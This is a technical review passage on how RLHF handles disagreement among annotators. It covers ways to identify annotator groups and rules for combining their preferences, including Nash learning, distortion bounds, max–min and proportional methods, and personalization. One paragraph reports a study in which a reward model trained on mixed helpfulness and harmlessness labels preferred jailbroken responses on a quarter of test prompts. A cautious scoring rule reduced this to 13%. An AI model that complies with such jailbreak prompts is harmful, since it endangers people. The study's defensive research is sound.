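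One comparison per annotator still does not show how opinions spread around the average. If every annotator has an exact opposite, all comparisons split 50/50, whether people disagree about taxes or about length. Two comparisons per annotator are enough to distinguish these two kinds of disagreement. If people disagree about taxes, someone who picks the article supporting a tax in one pair will tend to do so in another. If they disagree about length, the same will be true of someone who picks the longer or the shorter article. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per annotator identify the whole distribution of weights, however many groups it contains.

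The proof assumes developers can produce a pair of responses that differ in any combination of features they choose, which is hard with real text. The number of annotators needed grows only polynomially with the number of features, but it could still be large.

The questions need to vary. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) considers developers who repeat the same comparison a fixed number of times per person. Whatever that number is, some pair of populations will give identical answers but call for opposite rankings. In the Pell Grant example, two repeats would be enough, since 38% of students would choose the other content both times, compared with 30% if everyone had the same slight preference. But other populations would match on two repeats and differ only on the third, others would differ only on the fourth, and so on.

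Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response could replace the second comparison. Ge and colleagues show that one question per annotator identifies the distribution if annotators answer only when they strongly prefer one of the two responses. In their proof, "strongly" means a fixed gap in reward, but people may use the word differently. Anthropic's early eight-point scale recorded strength of preference. Halpern and colleagues mention response time as another possible clue, but longer responses take longer to read, so developers would have to separate reading time from hesitation.

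### What a third option reveals

Best-of-three questions can reveal the groups even when every annotator answers only once. In the earlier example with two responses from category 1 (a and b) and one from category 2 (c), the groups make up 60% and 40% of annotators. In pairs, a and b each beat c with 60% of the vote and tie with each other. When all three appear together, c gets 40% of the choices, whereas the pairwise results would imply 25% if everyone had the same scores and followed the logit model.

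The standard fit to the three-way choices treats c's success as a sign of quality and gives it the highest score. But the extra 15 percentage points are also evidence that a and b share their supporters. A simple identity makes this precise. For any three responses x, y and z,

P(x, then y, then z) = P(y beats z in a pair) − P(y is chosen from all three)

This holds because anyone who ranks y above z either puts y first or puts x first and y second. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, use the identity to work out how often each full ranking occurs without asking anyone to rank all three. For the example it gives:

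| Ranking | Calculation | Share of annotators |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.6 − 0.3 | 30% |
| b, a, c | 0.6 − 0.3 | 30% |
| c, a, b | 0.5 − 0.3 | 20% |
| c, b, a | 0.5 − 0.3 | 20% |
| a, c, b | 0.4 − 0.4 | 0% |
| b, c, a | 0.4 − 0.4 | 0% |

No annotator ranks c between a and b. The 60% who rank it last are one group, and the 40% who rank it first are the other. Under the logit model with shared scores, 30% of rankings would have c in the middle. A developer can therefore recover both groups and their sizes from the same best-of-three answers that lead a standard fit to favor the smaller group, as long as the developer also has pairwise votes on the same responses and does not assume IIA.

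Cherapanamjeri and colleagues assume that people's values for the responses follow a joint normal distribution, which describes how much people like each response on average and which responses tend to appeal to the same people. They prove that pairwise votes can never determine which responses tend to appeal to the same people. For instance, when all the averages are equal, every pair splits 50/50 regardless. Best-of-three choices determine both the averages and the pattern of shared appeal, up to an overall shift and scale.

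A normal distribution describes tastes that vary continuously around a single average, not two separate groups. The proof also excludes pairs like a and b, which are near-duplicates, because it requires people's values for any two responses to vary at least somewhat independently. The researchers report better predictions of individual preferences on several real datasets. But their method estimates a separate relationship for each pair of responses, so every response has to appear in many questions. In RLHF most responses are new, so developers would need a way to apply what they learn about one response to others.

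*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) makes that connection through features. Each annotator has their own weights on the features and chooses according to a logit model. If half the annotators have exactly the opposite weights from the other half, every pair splits 50/50, so one pairwise choice per annotator cannot identify the weights. The paper uses a 2012 theorem from econometrics to show that one best-of-three choice per annotator is enough to identify them, given unlimited annotators.

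This result requires the features to vary in every direction and extreme weights to be rare enough. It also requires the responses shown to be unrelated to the annotator's preferences. The last condition is plausible when a company assigns prompts at random, but less so when people write their own. For example, if the users who ask a chatbot about God are mostly religious, their prompts are related to their preferences.

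Learning one person's exact weights is much harder than learning how weights are distributed in a population. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a developer could learn a person's exact weights from comparisons between pairs of responses, but would need at least as many different pairs from that person as there are features. That can be far more than PRISM participants supplied.

### Fitting a spread of scores

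Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which works with ordinary anonymous pairs. The reward model gives each response a distribution over possible scores instead of a single score. One version estimates the distribution's mean and variance. The categorical version divides the scale into levels and gives each level a probability. The predicted probability that response a beats response b is the probability that a score drawn from a's distribution exceeds one drawn from b's. Training adjusts the distributions to fit the recorded choices.

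The method then measures explained variance, the share of variation in the scores that comes from differences between responses. The rest is the spread within each response's range of scores. Low explained variance suggests that the choices depend on something missing from the data, such as who was judging or by what standard.

The researchers tried this on an Anthropic dataset with two parts. Annotators chose the more helpful response in one part and the less harmful response in the other. Explained variance was 0.89 and 0.77 when they trained on each part alone, but fell to 0.53 when they mixed the parts without labeling them.

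Mixing the labels also made the standard reward model vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts written to get a chatbot to comply with harmful requests. Many jailbreaks set helpfulness against harmlessness. The standard model scored the jailbroken response higher on 25% of test prompts. The researchers cut this to 13% by using the categorical version and judging each response by the low end of its range of scores. This rule marks down a response that looks excellent by one standard and terrible by the other, because such a response has a wide range.

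The researchers could easily interpret the fall in explained variance because they could compare the mixed data with each part alone. A developer with only the mixed data could not tell whether an explained variance of 0.53 came from conflicting standards or from careless annotators. In the dichotomy model, if both categories are equally common, a 60/40 vote gives an explained variance of about 0.03 (assuming normal distributions with equal spread). The value is the same whether annotators form two groups with firm, opposite preferences or all lean slightly toward the same category, because the recorded votes are identical.

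The ranges also do not show which responses appeal to the same people. Two political articles may both have wide ranges whether they please the same readers or opposite ones. The cautious rule would penalize any divisive article, even one that 60% of readers want. The rule works well against jailbreaks because most developers agree that avoiding serious harm should take priority over being helpful.

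### Sorting annotators into groups

When the data record which choices came from the same annotator, developers can try to sort annotators into groups directly. Chidambaram and colleagues do this with a version of DPO based on expectation–maximization, a standard statistical method for finding hidden groups. The developer chooses the number of groups, K, and starts with K copies of the language model. Training then alternates between two steps.

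The first step estimates each annotator's group. The chance that an annotator belongs to group k is proportional to

(group k's estimated share of annotators) × (product of the probabilities that policy k gives to the annotator's choices)

The second step updates the group shares and retrains each policy with DPO, weighting each annotator's choices by the probability that the annotator belongs to that policy's group. Better policies lead to better estimates of which group each annotator belongs to, and those estimates improve the policies.

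This can work quickly in the dichotomy model. Suppose each annotator has judged five mixed pairs, and the two policies start out only slightly different, with the first predicting a category 1 choice 60% of the time and the second 40%. A member of group 1 has chosen category 1 all five times, so the odds that they belong with the first policy are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%. After retraining, the policies predict category 1 choices 92% and 16% of the time, and the next round assigns the same annotator to the correct group with a probability of 99.99%.

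With one mixed pair per annotator, the first round moves the policies to 69% and 50%, with nearly equal shares. Together they predict the overall 60% vote exactly, so further rounds change nothing. Neither policy matches a real group, and a different starting point would have produced different policies that fit equally well.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the case with one answer per person on three simulated personalities, making up 30%, 30% and 40% of users. Two of them had exactly opposite preferences. The table shows how often the best policy for each personality predicted its choices:

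| Training method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Expectation–maximization, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Expectation–maximization, best of three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate DPO, true groups known and more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

In line with the theory, best-of-three answers modestly improved predictions for the two opposed personalities, but predictions for the third personality became slightly worse. An annotator who picks the best of three also rejects two responses instead of one, so part of the improvement may come from having more information per answer.

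The second experiment gave the method much more information. Simulated users from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan each answered 32 opinion questions, with probabilities that matched their country's survey results. Expectation–maximization raised accuracy for Britain, the smallest group, from 68.1% to 71.0%. But accuracy fell slightly for Indonesia and Mexico, and the average across all users rose only from 73.9% to 74.2%. People within each country also disagree, so countries are not very distinct groups.

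These figures also depend on someone picking the best policy for each group afterward. In practice, a developer would have to work out which policy suits each new user. The method is also sensitive to its starting point, and it assumes a fixed number of groups, although real tastes may vary continuously.

In 2025, Halpern and colleagues described an alternative that fits a small set of reward functions, without sorting annotators into groups, so that the functions' combined votes match the annotators' recorded votes. This preserves disagreement that a single reward function would average away. But if the data contain only anonymous comparisons between pairs of responses, many different sets will match the votes, and the set that training finds may not correspond to actual people.

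### Inferring a user's type from a few labels

Variational preference learning does not require a fixed number of groups. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) train an encoder and a reward model together. The encoder takes a few of one user's choices and produces a probability distribution over short lists of numbers, each representing a possible user type. The reward model then scores each response using a type drawn from this distribution.

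Developers train the networks to predict the user's choices, with a penalty for distributions that are too far from a common starting distribution. The penalty makes the encoder less likely to infer too much from a few labels. Developers can then train one policy that takes the user's type as an input and adapts to new users after a few comparisons.

Pairwise choices reveal only differences between scores, so the learned rewards can have very different scales for different users, which makes it difficult to train one policy for everyone. Poddar and colleagues therefore put the rewards on a bounded scale by using the predicted chance that a response wins its comparisons.

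Experiments compared the method with standard RLHF in simulated robot tasks and with both standard and distributional reward models on language data. In the robot tasks, standard RLHF averaged conflicting preferences, and its policies failed to complete the task the way any group wanted. With language models, the method predicted users' preferences 10% to 25% better than existing approaches.

The number of labels needed to identify a user's group depends on which pairs the user sees. In the dichotomy model, one mixed pair is enough. In the earlier example, where 32% of random pairs are mixed, five random pairs would identify the group 85% of the time and ten would identify it 98% of the time. A developer who deliberately chose a mixed pair would need only one label. Poddar and colleagues use the encoder's uncertainty to select the most informative questions.

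Real users are harder to classify, as the small benefit of individual profiles in PRISM-X suggests.

### Learning one policy from agreement

Some developers want a single policy that maximizes the average reward across types of user. Shirali and colleagues ask whether developers can train such a policy directly, as DPO does. Standard DPO does not optimize for this average, because it infers a lead from the average vote and treats it as the average lead. In the Pell Grant example, the 55% vote gives the other content a lead of 0.20, but the true average lead is −0.30.

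Shirali and colleagues' method can partly correct this error if the developer has two comparisons from each user. The second comparison provides information about how much users differ, which a single comparison does not. The correction is approximate and works best when those differences are small.

An exact method requires a label from every type of user on every pair, and it learns only from pairs on which all types agree. This sounds like a way of ignoring disagreement, but the arithmetic works. If two types of user score response a higher by g₁ and g₂, the odds that both choose a rather than both choosing b are

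exp(g₁) × exp(g₂) = exp(g₁ + g₂)

A Bradley–Terry fit to the unanimous pairs recovers the sum of the two types' leads, which is twice their average. Strong preferences count for more because annotators who hold them rarely choose the other response. When one type has a strong preference and the other only a slight one, nearly all the unanimous labels favor the response that the first type prefers.

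The method wastes a large amount of data. To represent the students in the Pell Grant example, each panel would need four high-income students and one low-income student, and all five would agree on only 1.2% of comparisons. In the dichotomy model, the groups never agree on a mixed pair, so the method would have no evidence about which category to prefer. Shirali and colleagues prove that any direct loss that reliably finds the policy with the highest average reward must ignore the pairs on which types disagree.

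Selecting unanimous pairs from an ordinary dataset would not have the same effect, because the annotators on each pair are a random sample and do not represent every type. With groups of 60% and 40%, when three random annotators agree on a mixed pair, the odds that they prefer category 1 are 27 to 8, compared with 3 to 2 in the population. To use all their data, including the disagreements, developers have to train a separate reward model for each type and combine them, which takes more computing power and storage.

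## What each rule for combining preferences gives the two groups

Developers who know how annotators divide still have to decide what the policy should aim for. In the dichotomy model, the options are easy to compare. If a share q of the output comes from category 1, members of group 1 get an average reward of q and members of group 2 get 1 − q. For groups of 60% and 40%, this gives:

| Rule | Category 1's share of output | Reward, group 1 | Reward, group 2 | Population average |
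|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize average reward | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Nash learning, no penalty | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Match the groups' shares | 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Maximize the worse-off group's reward | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Answer each user by group | 100% for group 1, 0% for group 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Nash learning looks for a policy that no other policy can beat in a vote. In this model it gives the same result as maximizing average reward, because the category most people prefer also has the higher average reward.

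If everyone gets the same policy, the two groups' rewards add up to 1, so one group can gain only if the other loses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups. Any policy that treats all users alike has an average reward of 1/2, while a policy that is given each user's group can reach 1.

How much equality lowers the average reward depends on the sizes of the groups. If group 1 were 99% of the population, maximizing the worse-off group's reward would still give each category half of the output, for an average reward of 0.50. Maximizing the average would give 0.99, and matching each category's share of the output to its group's share of the population would give 0.98.

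The rules differ more when there is a compromise response. Let A be group 1's favorite and B group 2's, and let both groups place the same value on a compromise, C. The table shows what each rule produces and the average reward:

| Rule | C is worth 0.9 | C is worth 0.55 | C is worth 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize average reward | C (0.90) | A (0.60) | A (0.60) |
| Nash learning, no penalty | A (0.60) | A (0.60) | A (0.60) |
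| Match the groups' shares | A and B, 60/40 (0.52) | A and B, 60/40 (0.52) | A and B, 60/40 (0.52) |
| Maximize the worse-off group's reward | C (0.90) | C (0.55) | A and B, 50/50 (0.50) |
| Answer each user by group | A or B (1.00) | A or B (1.00) | A or B (1.00) |

Nash learning and proportional output use only people's rankings, so they ignore C whether it is excellent or nearly worthless. The two rules that maximize a reward respond to C's value, but they require a measure of how much people like C, which pairwise choices alone do not provide.

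### Nash learning and the majority winner

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the single reward with a contest between two policies. Each policy answers the same prompt, and a preference model predicts which answer a randomly chosen annotator would prefer. The goal of training is to find the policy whose worst result against any rival is as good as possible.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that, without a penalty for departing from the base policy, this gives the same result as a voting rule called maximal lotteries. The rule always picks the majority winner if there is one. Otherwise, it mixes responses so that no other mixture would get more votes.

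In the dichotomy model, switching all of a policy's output from category 2 to category 1 raises its chance of winning by p − 1/2, where p is group 1's share of annotators. This is true whatever the rival does, so the best policy always produces category 1. With a penalty of weight β, the result is

new odds of category 1 = base odds × exp[(p − 1/2)/β]

If the base policy produces category 1 80% of the time and β is 0.1, a 60% majority that prefers category 1 gets it in 92% of outputs under Nash learning, compared with 99.6% under standard RLHF. Nash learning moves the policy less at the same β because it uses the majority's margin of 0.1, while standard RLHF uses a fitted score gap of 0.41. At β = 0.01, Nash learning also produces category 1 more than 99.99% of the time.

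Nash learning therefore does little for the smaller group. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that without a penalty, Nash learning gives everything to a majority of barely more than half, just as standard RLHF does. If a few annotators change their minds, the whole output switches to what the other group prefers.

Nash learning has a clearer advantage when there are more than two kinds of response. In the earlier example with four responses, standard RLHF favors the compromise C, but Nash learning picks the majority winner A no matter how common D is.

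In the *Jackpot!* simulation described earlier, adding a third option reversed standard RLHF's choice, but a policy trained by a method related to Nash learning stayed with the majority's favorite. The simulation used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and 2,048 simulated comparisons between color names. When the votes formed a cycle, the Nash-style policy produced each color about a third of the time, while standard RLHF settled on one color arbitrarily. These results confirm the theory, but they don't show how well the method works on long responses, because the test used one-word answers.

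The votes in the earlier Paris example also form a cycle. The maximal lottery for those votes produces romance 40% of the time, art 20% and food 40%. If someone adds restaurants as an exact copy of food, the two share food's 40%, and the probabilities of romance and art stay the same. Halpern and colleagues warn that a near-copy can still change the mixture, however close it is to the original.

There are moral as well as practical reasons to follow the majority. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, says that majority rule is the default way to settle disagreements, and that many philosophers think it gives even the losing side a reason to accept the result. This moral argument is weaker when the groups are fixed and the same 40% lose on every issue.

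### How much average reward a method can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average reward a method can lose when it uses only pairwise choices. Its measure, distortion, is the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means the method can lose half of the achievable reward.

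In this model, every person's reward for a response lies between 0 and 1. A person who gives two responses rewards of u and v prefers the first with probability σ(η(u − v)), where σ is the logistic function and η measures how sharply choices follow rewards. At η = 5, someone who values the first response at 1 and the second at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. As η grows, people choose so consistently that their choices no longer show whether a preference is strong or weak.

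With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

Nash learning achieves this bound given unlimited data. It guarantees 92% of the best average reward at η = 1, 39% at η = 5 and 20% at η = 10.

The proof that Nash learning meets the bound is short. Let c = [σ(η) − 1/2]/η. For any rewards u and v between 0 and 1,

2σ(η(u − v)) − 1 ≤ 2η(u/4 − cv)

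The left side is a response's chance of winning a vote minus its chance of losing. Suppose the response worth u comes from the Nash policy and the one worth v comes from the policy with the highest average reward. Averaged over people and responses, the left side can't be negative, because no policy beats the Nash policy. The right side then can't be negative either, so the Nash policy's average reward is at least 4c times the best possible average.

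A simple population comes close to this worst case. Suppose 19% of people value B at 1 and A at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0.1 and B at 0. At η = 5, A wins 50.5% of the vote, so Nash learning always produces A, with an average reward of 0.081. B would have given 0.19, 2.3 times as much.

Standard RLHF has weaker guarantees than Nash learning. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion can reach at least about η when η is large, twice the figure for Nash learning, but never exceeds a constant multiple of η². These bounds assume that the policy can move freely. If it must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the base policy, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but the distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially with η, or without limit if the two responses being compared are not drawn independently. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

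Collecting more comparisons from each person doesn't remove the lower bound for either RLHF or Nash learning. To avoid the bound, a method would have to take into account which answers came from the same person, and neither of them does.

These bounds describe worst cases, and the dichotomy model is not one of them. Its annotators are perfectly consistent, so η is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee, but Nash learning achieves the highest average reward possible for a single policy. The bounds are a reason to prefer Nash learning when developers know little about the population, but they do not predict how much reward a typical model loses.

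### Protecting the worse-off group

These bounds all concern the average, which can be high even when a policy gives some people nothing. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) therefore propose maximizing the reward of the worst-off group.

They begin with what they call an impossibility result for a single reward. They compare the standard RLHF policy with the policy that would be best for one group alone, judging both by that group's own reward and subtracting the usual penalty. The standard policy falls short by at least

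constant × ε × (1 − w)

where w is the group's share of annotators and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. The constant depends on the penalty and on the models. The guaranteed shortfall is therefore larger for smaller and more unusual groups.

The result is weaker evidence against using a single reward than its name suggests, because the comparison is with a policy made for one group. When two groups want opposite things, no shared policy can be ideal for both. Chakraborty and colleagues' own method gives each group in the dichotomy model 0.5 instead of 1.

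The method first sorts annotators into groups and fits a reward model to each. At every training step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and moves the policy toward what that group prefers. If the base policy produces category 1 80% of the time, training increases category 2's share until the two are even, unless the KL penalty stops it earlier. At β = 1, category 1 still makes up about 60% of the output, and the shares become even only when β is below about 0.72.

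The first experiment used GPT-2, a small early language model, to write movie reviews. In the preference data, 80% of the simulated annotators wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Standard RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the max–min policy produced reviews that were both positive and short. This is an improvement, but the two groups' preferences did not conflict, since a review can easily be both. The experiment shows that standard RLHF can miss a response that suits everyone, but it doesn't show how to divide the output when no such response exists.

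The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model, and GPT-4 played annotators from two groups. The researchers trained standard reward models on different mixes of the groups and measured how well each model predicted the two groups' choices. They also had GPT-4 judge, by each group's preferences, how often the tuned policy beat the original model. The table shows the results for one of three pairs of groups:

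| Training | Reward accuracy, group 1 | Reward accuracy, group 2 | Win rate, group 1 | Win rate, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Standard, groups 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Standard, groups 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Standard, groups 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max–min | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Once group 1 was twice as large, the standard reward model predicted group 2's choices no better than chance. The max–min policy did much better for group 2 and no worse for group 1, which again suggests that the groups' preferences were partly compatible. In the other two pairs, group 2's win rate was about 56% with max–min training and 45% to 46% with standard training at 10:1.

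The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the max–min method. Its groups were originally the same size, so the 1:1 row is the fairest baseline, and group 2 gains 8 points over it. Each win rate also comes from only 50 prompts, so it could easily shift by 7 points by chance.

Group-robust optimization has a similar aim but can give a very different result. Coyne describes a 2024 method by Ramesh and colleagues that gives priority to the groups with the worst cumulative loss. In the dichotomy model, the larger of the two groups' losses on a mixed pair is smallest when neither category leads. In DPO, a lead of zero means the policy does not change, so category 1 keeps its original 80% and group 2's reward stays at 0.2. The method equalizes how badly the model predicts the two groups' choices, but not the groups' rewards. Brodkey and colleagues also distinguish protecting a group's training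 loss from protecting its reward.

Even when developers do target reward, a max–min rule does not account for group size. Suppose three groups of 60%, 39% and 1% each want a different category. The rule gives each category a third of the output, and the average reward falls to 0.33. Supporters can reply that the 1% would otherwise get nothing. But developers who define the groups have great power over the result, because adding one more small group with unusual tastes reduces every other group's share of the output.

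### Matching the groups' shares

Proportional output takes group size into account without letting the larger group take everything. It also has a justification beyond the appeal of copying the population. Suppose developers maximize the product of everyone's rewards instead of their average, an objective that Halpern and colleagues describe as more egalitarian. (It is called Nash welfare, but it is unrelated to Nash learning.) For 100 people in the dichotomy model, the product is

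q^60 × (1 − q)^40

which is largest when q is 0.6. The product is zero if anyone gets nothing, so the rule protects even a small group, but a larger group has more factors in the product and gets more of the output.

With only two categories, pairwise votes show the right proportions directly. Kim and colleagues prove that this breaks down in general, because populations with different favorites can produce identical votes. For example, this population would produce exactly the same pairwise votes as the one in the earlier example with four responses:

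| Ranking | Share of annotators |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 40% |
| A, C, D, B | 20% |
| C, D, B, A | 40% |

A proportional policy should divide its output between A and B for the original population and between A and C for this one, but a developer who sees only the votes can't tell which population produced them.

Kim and colleagues' method works out which sets of group sizes are consistent with the votes and builds a policy close to them. It guarantees each group's favorite a share of the output that is at least some fraction of the group's share of the population, which is weaker than exact proportionality. It also limits how much output a group can win for its favorite by misreporting. A group can never get all of the output unless it is the whole population. Developers can adjust the method to favor the majority winner more strongly. The guarantee depends only on each group's first choice,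 which is why a proportional policy gives no weight to a compromise worth 0.9 to everyone.

The set of reward functions described earlier, whose combined votes match the annotators', can also produce proportional output. Each function has its own policy. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proves that the number of functions needed for an average error of ε grows at most in proportion to 1/ε. The set also doesn't need functions with extreme preferences. In the dichotomy model, two functions with weights of 60% and 40% are enough.

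Developers can pick one policy from such a set at random for each request, which gives proportional output. Halpern and colleagues also mention showing users several answers together. In the dichotomy model, showing one answer from each category would give everyone something they want, even if the developer knew nothing about the user. The response would be longer, though, which matters if people disagree about length.

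### Answering each user by group

Personalization is the only rule in the table that gives everyone a reward of 1, and it is useful even with imperfect knowledge of the groups. Suppose a developer gives every user category 1 until the user's choices show that they belong to group 2. Nobody does worse than under majority rule. If five comparisons identify 85% of users, as in the earlier example, the average reward rises from 0.60 to 0.94.

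Brodkey and colleagues study developers who already know which groups each user belongs to. If the groups don't overlap, developers can run Nash learning separately for each one. But people belong to many groups at once, and treating every combination separately would leave too little data for each. Their method therefore keeps one policy per group and answers each user with a weighted mixture of the policies for that user's groups. Training needs only one comparison per user. As the data grow, every group gets the guarantee that Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole, and the guarantee is close to perfect for a group whose members share a favorite. To get this guarantee, a group with 4% of users needs about ten times as many users in total as a group with 40%.

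The researchers tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They generated one comparison per person from the ratings and then measured each group's distortion. A distortion of 1.28 means that the best single policy for that group would have given its members 28% more reward. Averaged over the runs, the distortion for the worst-served group was:

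| Method | Coffee ratings | Ratings of six written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture by group | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of each option, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, Nash learning raised the population's average reward but left the worst-served group worse off than with no training. The second study used ratings from a language model playing people with different backgrounds. Two of the six answers in that study were factually wrong, which explains why choosing at random did so badly. The researchers selected the groups partly because their tastes differed, so these gains may be larger than a developer would get from arbitrary groups.

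In a smaller study, *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (August 2026) tested separate reward models without giving the method group labels. They simulated 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. A single reward model predicted 46.9% of choices correctly. Sorting the raters into three clusters and fitting a model to each raised this to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

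The evidence is weak. Although the paper describes one group as the majority, each group had 20 raters, so the study could not test whether a larger group overrides a smaller one. The single reward model predicted choices less accurately than chance, possibly because it had 768 input features and only about 730 training comparisons, which may have been too few for reliable learning. The researchers trained no policy, so the study measures only how well the reward models predicted choices.

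In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues more broadly that a pooled model is trained for an average user who may not exist, and that it serves people with unusual tastes worse on every topic. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15% to 30% over models without personalization on LaMP, a benchmark for personalized text. In PRISM-X, where real users compared the models, the gains were small.

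One objection is that the developer may not know a user's group, or may get it wrong, and that people's tastes change with their mood and task. Gârbacea replies that some preferences, such as communication style, are fairly stable, and that a system can ask when it is unsure. Identifying someone's group can also be intrusive. To give conservatives and liberals the commentary they prefer, a developer has to infer users' politics. Gârbacea acknowledges that models can infer sensitive facts from seemingly harmless preferences, and that a detailed profile would make the user easier to manipulate.

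Another objection is that personalization reinforces what people already believe. The dichotomy model doesn't account for this harm, because it assigns a reward of 1 when readers see only their own side, however long that continues. Gârbacea wants systems to keep showing people opposing views, and notes that many users don't want to be trapped in a bubble. Pooled models also affect public debate. Gârbacea cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

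The hardest objection is that some answers affect other people. A preference for short answers affects only the user, but a preference for false rumors about a neighbor can harm the neighbor. Gârbacea would let users decide style, tone, length and technical depth, add safeguards on questions of values, and apply the same standards to everyone on accuracy, safety and harm to others.

That division is sensible, but it doesn't resolve some of the sharpest disagreements. If 60% of people think a model should refuse a dangerous request and 40% think it should comply, the developer can't give each group what it wants, because complying may endanger other people. The developer has to choose one standard for everyone, so it still needs a rule for combining preferences.

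### Different rules for different qualities

Coyne argues that developers shouldn't look for one rule to cover everything, because annotators play different roles in different questions. Sometimes they stand in for the designers. Sometimes they provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. And sometimes they have authority to decide because they represent the public. The appropriate way to combine their choices depends on the role:

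| Question | Annotators' role | How to combine their choices |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Stand in for the designers | Majority vote is usually enough |
| Is this medication dosage correct? | Evidence about a fact | Majority vote is usually enough |
| Is it offensive to repeat this song lyric? | Evidence about community standards | Keep the share of votes on each side |
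| Should the model take a side in a political controversy? | Authority as representatives | Depends on what is fair and legitimate |

When all annotators want the same thing, a majority vote corrects random errors instead of silencing a smaller group. If each annotator is right about a medication's dosage 60% of the time, a panel of 101 would be right about 98% of the time. A rule that protected the 40% who were wrong would only make the model less accurate.

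The annotators' role also affects who should judge. InstructGPT's developers said they were training the model to follow their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This filter makes sense if annotators stand in for the designers, but if they are meant to represent the public, it could remove most of the smaller group before anyone combines the votes.

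Sorting questions by role can itself be controversial. The question of who won the 2020 US presidential election has a correct answer, but Coyne treats whether a model should give it or decline to answer as a matter for public authority. Someone who sees the question as purely factual would use a different rule and might get a different policy.

Coyne recommends collecting and combining judgments separately for each quality. Developers would then need to decide how much each quality counts when, for example, the most accurate answer is also the most offensive. Developers using standard RLHF already make that choice implicitly when they reduce everything to one score. Coyne doesn't settle who should make it, but suggests asking again whether it should be the designers, people with relevant evidence, or representatives of the public.
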